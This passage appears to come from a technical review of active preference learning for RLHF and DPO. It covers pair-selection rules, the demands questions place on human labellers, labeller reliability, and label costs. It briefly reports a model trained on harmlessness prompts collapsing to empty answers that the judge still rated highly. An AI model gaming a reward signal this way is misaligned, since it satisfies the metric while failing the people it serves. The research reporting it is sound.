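Melikidze and colleagues saved labels by generating many more responses than they used. Thirty models each answered about 60,000 prompts, producing roughly 1.8 million responses in an estimated 600 GPU hours. To make selection rules easier to compare, they had the judge score every response in advance, which took another 600 GPU hours. Selecting pairs and retraining the ensemble took 32 GPU hours.

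In normal use, the judge would score only the two selected responses per prompt, which would reduce its share to about 40 hours. But all 30 models would still have to answer every prompt before the rule could choose, whereas random selection can pick two models first and generate only their responses. By a rough calculation, 60,000 random pairs would then take about 80 GPU hours to generate and judge, while 10,000 DRTS pairs would take about 110. Needing six times fewer labels may therefore save no computation with an AI judge, but it could be well worth the extra responses when the labellers are experts, whose time costs far more.

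The label count also leaves out the data used to train the existing reward model, which supplied the ensemble's features. Those features gave the ensemble a much better start than the untrained networks in Clarke's experiments had, but they may not work as well in a specialised field.

The judge labelled all the pairs, without any human annotators. In a test on AlpacaEval data, its scores agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time. Its labels were also unusually consistent, because it scored each response separately and always preferred the one with the higher average score. People who disagree with each other would give noisier labels, especially on close pairs. This might increase the advantage of gap-seeking rules, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test it.

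## Random pairs against chosen pairs when a language model trains on its own answers

Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs from a pool of answers by 30 models and trained a new model only after the dataset was complete. In online DPO, a language model instead trains on its own answers while labelling continues. The model answers a batch of prompts, a labeller compares pairs of its answers, and the model trains on these comparisons before it answers the next batch.

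*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) found that training a language model on its own answers was more effective with chosen pairs than with random ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested much the same selection rule on newer models and found no consistent gain over random pairs, although each cycle took about 20 times as long when the pairs were chosen.

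### Prompts by entropy, then pairs by reward margin

The software first ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's answers. It estimates this from *M* answers that the current model *π* has written to the prompt *x*:

$$H(x)\approx-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Long answers also raise it, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its words.

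The software then picks pairs from the highest-entropy prompts, choosing those with the largest reward margin, which is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards in DPO. Suppose *β* is 0.2, and training has made one answer 150 times as probable as it was at the start and the other 1/150 as probable. Their implicit rewards are about 1 and −1, so the margin is about 2, and the model implicitly predicts an 88% chance that the labeller will prefer the first answer.

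Oh and colleagues call this rule uncertainty-based, but the name fits only how it chooses prompts. It chooses the pairs with the lowest model uncertainty, which is the opposite of uncertainty sampling.

### Win rates and time

The researchers fine-tuned four open models, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on good answers before online DPO. They used 10,000 examples per setting, from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback. The judges were three sizes of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa (small and weak), Beaver-7B (for safety) and Skywork (strong, with 8 billion parameters).

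For each combination of prompts, model and judge, Oh and colleagues compared three runs on random pairs with three on chosen pairs, using the same number of labels. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the fine-tuned model it had started from. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to check whether the model had lost general ability.

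Random pairs produced the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and chosen pairs in 10. These seven show the range of results:

| Prompts | Model | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, chosen | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
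| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With the GPT-5 judges, the rule produced lower win rates than random selection every time. On UltraFeedback, the model trained on chosen pairs won only 49% to 52% of comparisons, so it had barely changed or become slightly worse, while the model trained on random pairs won 53% to 58%. On the harmlessness prompts with GPT-5-mini, chosen pairs gave slightly better benchmark scores, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but lower win rates.

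One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds with the selection rule and 9 seconds without it. Most of the extra time went on generating more answers and calculating their entropies and margins. With an AI judge, the extra time is hard to justify when it brings no gain. It would matter less with human labellers, because a person spending a minute on each pair would need over an hour to judge a training batch of 64.

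### Collapses in general ability

Chosen pairs beat random pairs by more than ten percentage points in four combinations, and in all four, training on random pairs had lowered the model's average benchmark accuracy by more than 9 points. Random pairs beat chosen pairs by more than ten points in six combinations, but chosen pairs had caused a similar drop in only one of them.

Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts is the clearest case. With Beaver as the judge, the model's answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 in a sample were empty. The win rate was still above 70%, presumably because an empty answer is never harmful. Average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa with random pairs, but hardly changed with chosen pairs.

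The entropy ranking may have prevented the collapse, though Oh and colleagues did not test this. If a model starts giving the same empty answer to a prompt every time, the entropy for that prompt falls to almost zero, and the software stops choosing it.

But the protection was not reliable. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than 9 points on average with both random and chosen pairs. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B collapsed only with chosen pairs. The averages also depend on very few runs. Gemma-2B's loss of 9.6 points with Beaver has a standard deviation of 15.9, which is about what three runs would give if one had collapsed and the other two had not.

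### Why random pairs might be enough

Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own current answers are already informative, so two random ones make a good training example. They also argue that a modern model learns most of what it needs in pretraining, so preference training mainly changes its style, and a broad random sample is enough for that.

The researchers did not test this explanation directly. A test would apply the same rule to a less informative pool, or to models that differ only in how much pretraining they had. The study covers only one selection rule, models of up to 7 billion parameters, and labels from AI judges. They leave open whether the result would hold for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

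### An earlier null result with ensembles

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that choosing informative pairs did no better than random selection when training reward models on human judgements. They began with about 93,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. For each of 4,096 labels, their software drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human answer for the pair that looked most informative.

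Over five runs, none of three rules for choosing pairs produced a reward model that predicted people's choices significantly better than random selection did. The first rule selected the pair with a prediction closest to 50%, the second selected the pair on which an ensemble disagreed most, and the third selected the pair that a randomly selected member of the ensemble rated highest.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a simulated labeller on all the human answers, so they knew the exact probability of each answer it gave. They checked whether the ensemble disagreed most on the pairs it predicted worst. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36, with 42 members. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

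Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar. Each was a copy of the same pretrained language model, differing only in its new last layer and its random sample of the labels. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also limits how much the copies' predictions can differ. Gleave and Irving also point out that random selection may be a strong baseline for a task as narrow as summarising, and that newly written pairs might have been more informative than the existing ones.

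Later ensembles include features that keep their members' predictions from becoming too similar. Asghari and colleagues gave each of their 100 members a trainable network and a fixed random one, and added the two outputs. After training, two members can make similar predictions for labelled answers and still differ on unfamiliar ones, even though they share a language model.

Variety among the questions may matter too. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) favored varied prompts as well as uncertainty, and needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. None of Gleave and Irving's rules took variety into account.

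### The original positive result

Muldrew and colleagues trained two small language models, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair. When it judged 50 pairs twice as a check, it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5.

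In each round, the current model wrote new answers and the software selected 128 pairs for labelling. The researchers then reset the model to its original weights and trained it again on all the labels so far. They repeated the whole process with nine random seeds. Win rates for reviews are against the original model, and those for summaries are against summaries written by people:

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then margin |
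|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The standard errors are about 1 point or less, so most of the gains after the first round are probably real, though small. On film reviews, choosing pairs by entropy and margin did about as well as random choice with a third fewer pairs (512 instead of 768). Choosing by entropy alone brought little or no gain, and adding it to the margin did not help consistently, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

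The margin could not help in the first round because the implicit reward of every answer is zero before any training. This is an extreme form of the cold start that Clarke described.

The reason for using the margin is how DPO weights its examples. A pair gets a weight of 0.88 in the update if the model had put the losing answer ahead by 2, 0.5 if it had scored the answers equally, and 0.12 if it had put the winning answer ahead by 2. Muldrew and colleagues therefore wanted to find the pairs that the model gets confidently wrong.

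Before labelling, the software can't distinguish pairs that the model gets confidently wrong from pairs that it gets confidently right. If the model's confidence were accurate, it would be wrong about only 12% of pairs with a margin of 2. The average weight of those pairs would be 0.21, less than half that of a pair on which the model had no preference. By this measure, choosing large margins helps only if the model is badly overconfident. The models in the 2024 experiments seem to have been overconfident, since the batches chosen by margin contained many confident mistakes.

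### The same rule with opposite results

The 2024 and 2026 studies differ in their models, tasks, judges, number of labels and training schedule, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

Overconfidence could explain part of the difference. Muldrew and colleagues went through a few hundred labels 50 or 70 times in each round, which encourages overconfidence, while Oh and colleagues used each labelled pair for only four updates. But in a small test on film reviews, Muldrew and colleagues never reset the model and made a single update per batch. Choosing pairs by margin still clearly beat random selection over three runs, so the training schedule is probably not the whole explanation.

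The number of labels may also explain the difference. On film reviews, the lead from choosing pairs by margin shrank from 6 points with 256 labels to 2 points with 768. Oh and colleagues compared their models after training on roughly 10,000 labelled pairs, and by then an early lead could have disappeared. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about final performance than about how quickly a model improves with its first few hundred labels.

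### Other rules for a model's own answers

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares Muldrew and colleagues' method, run with updates throughout training, with a method based on an ensemble and Thompson sampling, which needed fewer labels. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results than existing methods. Its method calculates how each candidate pair would change the model's weights and picks the pairs whose effects differ most from those of the pairs already chosen. This resembles D-optimal design, but uses the model's gradients instead of fixed features.

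Asghari and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that choosing which of a model's own answers to compare can help it learn. Their language model improved considerably faster when the two answers shown to the labeller were chosen from the 16 by ensemble disagreement than when they were chosen at random. The version with selection also had a more complex reward model, but the researchers found that the extra complexity didn't help the other versions.

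In one of their examples, a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, and the 16 answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A random draw could pick those two, and a labeller's choice between them would teach the model almost nothing about the right answer. The pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral".

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's own answers are informative enough without selection, but it does not refute Oh and colleagues' result. Asghari and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble instead of a single model's reward margin, and they trained a separate reward model. They also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, as DPO does, and found this much less effective. Their advantage could come from the selection rule, the reward model or both together.

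In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) came closer to separating these possibilities because they trained their language models with online DPO. For each prompt, the current model writes 20 answers, and each of 20 reward models votes for the best one. If the votes are divided, the labeller compares two of the answers. If the reward models mostly agree, they supply the label. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the labeller's.

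As a control, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the labeller at random and left everything else unchanged. On Llama-3.2-1B, sending the prompts with divided votes gave a higher average win rate over three runs than random selection at every label budget they compared. This is good evidence that ensemble disagreement can identify the prompts that need a real label.

However, the control does not show that those labels taught the model more. When the software picks prompts at random, the reward models have to label some of the cases they disagree about, and probably make more mistakes. Even on prompts where they mostly agreed, their labels matched the labeller's only 76% of the time. Part of the gain may come from avoiding bad automatic labels. A method that trains only on the labeller's answers, like the one Oh and colleagues tested, can't gain this way.

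The running time also grew by much less than a factor of 20, from about 11 hours for ordinary online DPO to about 27. A run used about 27,000 labels instead of 64,000. Even at 5 seconds per label, a person would need about 51 hours to provide the other 37,000.

### The pool and the measure of success

If Oh and colleagues' explanation is right, selection should help more when the candidate answers vary more in quality. Melikidze and colleagues' results fit this, since their best rule lost most of its advantage when it was limited to answers from large models. But their rule selected pairs with a large difference in quality, and they trained a model on a finished dataset. Nobody has tested one rule on both kinds of pool with the same model and training method.

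The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. Gleave and Irving measured how well a reward model predicted human choices, while the online studies mostly measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers. In Singhal and colleagues' main comparison, the judge was the reward model that had supplied the labels. Their method usually kept its lead over ordinary online DPO on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge. With Llama-3-8B, for example, it won 44.4% of comparisons after about 18,000 labels, compared with 40.5% for online DPO after about 38,000, though each figure comes from a single run. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, there was no clear difference between the two methods and the model before training.

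## What the questions demand of the person answering

A simulated teacher or an AI judge can answer any question, even if it is strange or the options are hard to tell apart, but a person may not know enough about the task, see no difference between the options, or lose patience. How often these problems occur depends on what the question compares and how the software chose it.

### Actions, states and trajectories

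Wirth and colleagues compare action, state and trajectory preferences by how demanding each is for the expert. Action preferences are the most demanding. Suppose a glass stands in a spill and the table-wiping robot can lift it or wipe around it. Wiping around the glass cleans more of the table in the next second, but lifting it is better if the robot then wipes underneath. An answer based only on the next second is hard to use, because it applies to that one situation and doesn't show how to trade a gain there against a loss elsewhere. To give a useful answer, the person has to know how the task is likely to go after each action. Learning is then easy, because the learner only has to take the preferred action in each state.

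State preferences are slightly less demanding because the person doesn't have to compare particular moves, but they still have to predict what could follow from each state. A table with crumbs heaped at the edge may look worse than one with wet streaks but be one sweep away from clean. If people ignore the future, their answers don't show whether the robot should pass through an excellent state once or spend a long time in good ones.

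According to Wirth and colleagues, trajectory preferences are arguably the least demanding to give, because the person can see how each attempt turned out. The learner then has to solve the temporal credit assignment problem, which means working out which steps mattered.

| Items compared | What the person has to judge | What the learner has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in the same state | The long-term result of each action | What to do in states nobody asked about |
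| Two states | How well things can go from each state | Which actions lead to the better states |
| Two trajectories | Which attempt turned out better | Which steps made the difference |

One method in Wirth and colleagues' survey makes it easier for an expert to judge which action is better by showing sample trajectories that begin with each action and continue under a given policy. The expert can then compare outcomes instead of predicting them.

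Short clips fall between states and trajectories because the person may have to guess how a movement ends. Assmus and colleagues assume this in their formula for clip length.

### Knowledge of the task

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, express the common view that preference feedback "requires little domain expertise or training" and places low cognitive demands on people. Akrour (2024), the lead developer of APRIL, agrees in the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* that the approach assumes very little expertise. But Akrour objects that current methods based on deep networks unrealistically require 500 or more answers, and that most of the research has used simulated users.

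Anyone can press a button to choose a clip, but whether they know which clip is better depends on the subject. Christiano and colleagues' contractors had instructions and practice but failed to teach the system to play Qbert. Akrour attributes this to the game being too abstract. Akrour's project applies preference learning to crop management, where software decides when to plant, water and fertilise. Someone who has never farmed could compare two simulated seasons, but probably wouldn't know whether a larger harvest justified the extra fertiliser.

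Many studies avoid this problem by giving participants the knowledge they need. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), participants played mushroom foragers, and the researchers trained them to read a reward function and calculate how tasty each mushroom was. This lets researchers check whether the software learned the correct reward. But this design tests whether people can apply a preference someone else has written down, which is easier than working out their own.

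Active querying seems to require expertise from the designer, who must decide which features to use, rather than from the labeller. Choosing a question by information gain doesn't change the response options or the facts of the task, and ordinary users in Bıyık and Sadigh's work taught a driving simulator by answering actively chosen questions. In specialised subjects, though, active selection can make the questions harder. Once a reward model has learned to reject obviously wrong legal answers, an uncertainty-based rule will tend to pick pairs that differ on some finer point of law. A layperson who coped well with random pairs may not know enough to judge these.

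### Telling close options apart

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a question that is useful only in theory. A robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the best. To split the range in half, the robot would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can see the difference.

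One study compared two rules for choosing questions, information gain and volume removal, which can favour questions that compare identical trajectories. Fifteen people used driving and throwing simulations, and 12 used a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in a random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen each one. After every answer, they rated how easy the choice had been.

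On all three tasks, people found the information-gain questions significantly easier. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour the software learned from those questions.

The study tested random selection only in simulations, where information gain led to slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection and volume removal led to more than either. The difficulty therefore seems to come from volume removal and not from active querying in general. However, the simulations favour information gain because the simulated users made mistakes according to the same formula that information gain uses to predict them.

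Another way to deal with close pairs is to let people say that the options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold *δ* to the Bradley–Terry model for the smallest difference a person notices:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R(A)-R(B))}},\qquad P(\text{about equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

If *δ* is 1 and trajectories A and B are equally good, the person answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If A is better by 3, the person picks A 88% of the time, answers "about equal" 10% of the time, and picks B 2% of the time. In the simulations, adding the "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers under every selection rule.

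The same work also covers when to stop asking. The designer gives each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the software subtracts this from the information gain to get the question's score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop once the best remaining question has a negative score. They also tried a penalty that is lower when two trajectories differ mainly in one feature, since such pairs should be easier to interpret. Choosing the penalty is hard because someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

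### Strange behaviour and long waits

Questions can also be hard to answer because the behaviour they show makes no sense. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that avoids aimless behaviour by sampling several possible sets of reward weights and working out the best behaviour for each. The method then shows the person the pair with the highest information gain. It also searches for surroundings that make the differences clear, for instance by moving objects on a table or changing road surfaces.

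Twenty-five people compared this method with two others. One built its questions from random movements in randomly altered surroundings, and the other used variations on the behaviour that looked best so far. Participants answered six questions per task, then rated how easy the choices were on a seven-point scale and completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about workload. The researchers also measured how well the learned reward correlated with the true one. These are the median results:

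| Source of the pairs | Ease | Workload | Correlation, tabletop task | Correlation, navigation task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best behaviour for different weights | 6.0 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random movements | 4.5 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best behaviour | 5.0 | 2.33 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

People found the random movements harder because of the candidate pool, not the selection rule, since the first two methods both chose pairs by information gain. In simulated navigation, random movements had been competitive with the new method, so a test without people would have missed this drawback. As in the mushroom study, the researchers told participants what to prefer, for example, that the robot should keep its cup of coffee away from electronics.

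Variations on one behaviour may instead be too similar. Akrour raises this concern about Hu and colleagues' method, where the pairs all come from the agent's latest attempts and people may find them hard to rank.

In the robot-arm study that combined a demonstration with comparisons, the system took about 45 seconds to generate each question it chose by volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that several users complained about this delay, and that one found it "tricky" to understand the questions.

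### Telling people what a question is about

One remedy for a puzzling question is to explain it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start with a robot that has learned from imperfect demonstrations. A person showing a robot arm how to carry coffee, for example, may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. An earlier method can identify the neglected feature from the demonstrations. The new software discards what it has learned about that feature, so selecting questions by information gain favours those about it. The software can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

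Twelve participants tried all four combinations, with and without the change in the software's belief and with and without the explanation. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The change in belief and the explanation both significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when the other was present.

The explanation made questions easier to answer and reduced workload. Changing the software's belief, and therefore its questions, had no detectable effect on workload (*p* = 0.985). This suggests that more informative questions need not be more tiring, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small difference. The researchers also specified which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test what happens when the software identifies the wrong one.

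Some participants disliked the explanations. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. The simulations suggest that these objections had a practical basis. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about a single feature show whether the person cares about it, but not how to weigh it against the other features.

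Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering questions with that of guiding the robot arm by hand, using data from another group of 12 people. Average physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. When physical demand was excluded, the workload scores were 20.1 and 22.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Answering questions clearly took less physical effort, but there is little evidence here that it took less mental effort.

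A question can also inform the person who answers it. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) reports an online survey in which people could infer from a robot's questions what it was learning. The researchers therefore designed a robot that chooses some questions partly to reveal what it has learned so far.

### Describing a change instead of choosing a clip

People often know why they dislike something a robot does, but they can't express the reason by choosing between two trajectories. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the user instead watches one trajectory and types a comment such as "move farther from the stove".

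To use these comments, the software first trains on pairs of trajectories with sentences that describe how they differ. It learns to represent each trajectory as a point and each sentence as a direction. When a user comments on a trajectory, the software adds the comment's direction to that trajectory's point to get the point for an imaginary, improved trajectory. It then treats the comment as a preference for the imaginary trajectory over the real one and applies the Bradley–Terry model.

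The software learns more from each comment by assuming that people mention the change that matters most to them. A user who asks for more distance from the stove could have asked for more speed instead. The software therefore also treats the imaginary trajectory based on the user's comment as better than those that other comments would have produced.

Hirota and colleagues ran three studies with ten people each, and the same ten took part in the first two. The robot had to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. In the first study, users commented on a poor trajectory, and the software used each comment to pick a better one. The second study tested language against ordinary comparisons. Each person gave 20 answers of each type about randomly chosen trajectories, with half the group starting with language and the other half with comparisons. After every five answers, they rated the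 trajectory the software ranked highest.

| Measure | Language | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People who found it time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| People who found it convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| People who found it adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In a survey at the end, users rated language 23.9% higher than comparisons on average. Answering in language also took 11.3% less time, including typing. Users rated the robot's behaviour over the whole session significantly higher with language.

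Users watched one trajectory per question instead of two, but the time saving is modest, probably because typing used up much of the time they saved. The 23.9% measures people's opinions of the two methods, not the accuracy of the learned reward. The participants had already used language feedback in the first study, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them. Before any of these people took part, the system needed 321 recorded trajectories and about 500 sentences, based on features that the researchers had designed. It may not correctly interpret comments about objects absent from that data.

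The third study tested active querying by having users give 20 comments in natural language on trajectories chosen by information gain and 20 on random ones. Average survey scores were 8.31% higher with the chosen trajectories, but the improvement in users' ratings of the robot's behaviour was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 trajectories to show. If none is repeated, two random sets of 20 share 12 or 13 trajectories on average, so the test had little chance of finding a large effect.

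Another study with people found a clearer benefit from choosing questions by information gain. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), participants marked on a scale how strongly they preferred one trajectory to another. After ten answers, the software predicted a separate set of answers better if it had chosen its questions this way than at random.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several people are available, software can choose the labeller as well as the question. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend D-optimal design to do both. They give each labeller *j* a reliability *β*<sub>j</sub>, which can differ between topics such as law and music. If *x* is the feature difference between two answers and *θ* the reward weights, the labeller prefers the first answer with probability *p*<sub>j</sub> = *σ*(*β*<sub>j</sub>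 *θ*·*x*). The software picks the question and labeller that maximise

$$\det\big(H+\beta_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\,xx^{\top}\big)$$

where *H* is the information from earlier answers. For a given pair, the best labeller is the one with the largest value of *β*²*p*(1 − *p*). This example has three labellers:

| Reward difference | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
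| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The most reliable labeller is by far the best choice for the close pair but the worst for the clear one, where they would pick the better answer 99.8% of the time. The middle labeller would pick it 95% of the time, and their occasional mistakes help show how large the difference is. By this formula, the most informative labeller for any pair picks the better answer about 92% of the time.

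Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable labeller is not always the most informative, and conclude that legal experts should not be the only people who judge answers to legal questions. This conclusion depends on a formula that assumes mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in quality between the answers grows. A layperson who always prefers the more confident legal answer makes the same mistake every time, so their choices don't show how much better the other answer is.

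In a simulation with 20 labellers and 1,000 labels, the average error in the learned weights was 3.30 when the software chose both questions and labellers at random. Actively selecting only the labellers reduced the error to 2.16, selecting only the questions reduced it to 1.48, and selecting both reduced it to 1.25.

The researchers then used PRISM, a public dataset that records who rated each language-model response. They turned its ratings into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. After 5,000 labels, each reward model picked the best of the two to four responses to each question. These are the average human ratings of the responses it picked:

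| What the software selected | Batches of 50 labels | Batches of 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and labellers | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Labellers only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Questions only | 68.4 | 68.4 |

Selecting both gave the best results, but it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Selecting only the questions did worse than random both times, although it had helped a lot in the simulation. The benefit of selecting both was larger on some outside tests. With batches of 50, for example, the reward model identified the better response in 90.6% of an easy set of pairs, compared with 79.0% when selection was random.

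The method requires estimating how reliable each group is on each topic, about 300 numbers in total, from existing preference data. To make the estimates possible, the researchers set every group's reliability to 1 on one topic, so the model can't represent one group as more reliable than another on that topic. In simulations, selection still worked well when the reliability values were moderately too high.

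### Labellers of unknown competence

Test questions with known answers can show how competent a new labeller is. Suppose the labeller is equally likely to be reliable, answering 90% of questions correctly, or to be guessing. After nine correct answers out of ten, the labeller is about 40 times as likely to be reliable as to be guessing. After six out of ten, the labeller is about 18 times as likely to be guessing as to be reliable. Ten test questions for every combination of the 14 groups and 22 topics above would take 3,080 answers, compared with the 5,000 labels used for training.

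In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues start from existing comparisons by a labeller who may not be very competent. Their algorithm, PSPL, combines these with new comparisons it collects as it learns. It maintains probability distributions over the reward and over how the environment responds to actions, so the old answers influence its choices but don't determine them. The researchers prove a limit on how far the final policy is expected to fall short of the best one. PSPL also outperformed existing methods in simulations and on image generation.

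Test questions work only when they have a correct answer. On a matter of taste, a labeller who often disagrees with everyone else may be careless or may want something different. A model that treats all disagreement as unreliability will give a minority's preferences less weight. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to learn an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's, or a compromise that works for different people. Contractors' pooled answers can't capture one person's taste, and Akrour argues that spreading the work among several people defeats the purpose of a personalised system.

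### The price of human and AI labels

Each answer about Christiano and colleagues' short clips cost about 0.7 cents at the US minimum wage. Comparing two long texts takes longer, and an expert's time costs more.

Melikidze and colleagues used about 80 GPU hours for 60,000 random pairs and about 670 for the same number of chosen pairs. The table below uses these times to show how the prices of computing and labor affect the case for selection. It assumes that a GPU costs $3 an hour, a crowd worker $15 and an expert $100, and that a person needs one minute per pair.

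| Labeller | Cost of a random pair | Cost of a chosen pair | Reduction in labels needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.4 cents | 3.4 cents | 8.4-fold |
| Crowd worker | 25 cents | 28 cents | 1.1-fold |
| Expert | $1.67 | $1.70 | 1.02-fold |

Selection saves money with an AI judge only if it reduces the number of labels by a factor of more than eight, while with an expert a 2% reduction is enough. Cheap AI labels therefore remove most of the financial case for selection, unless the chosen pairs also produce a better model, as Melikidze and colleagues' gap-seeking pairs did with DPO. Even AI labels can be expensive at a large scale; Tülu 3's cost roughly $10,000.

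AI labels are cheaper than human ones, but that doesn't make them interchangeable. Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time, but people also disagree with each other. If two people each give the majority's answer 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on only 62.5% of pairs. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether the judge is worse than a typical annotator.

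GPT-4 nearly always repeated its verdicts in Muldrew and colleagues' check, but this consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always picks the longer answer would also repeat itself. Where AI labels are cheap, software can instead select which pairs a person should judge, much as Singhal and colleagues' method determines when to ask its labeller.
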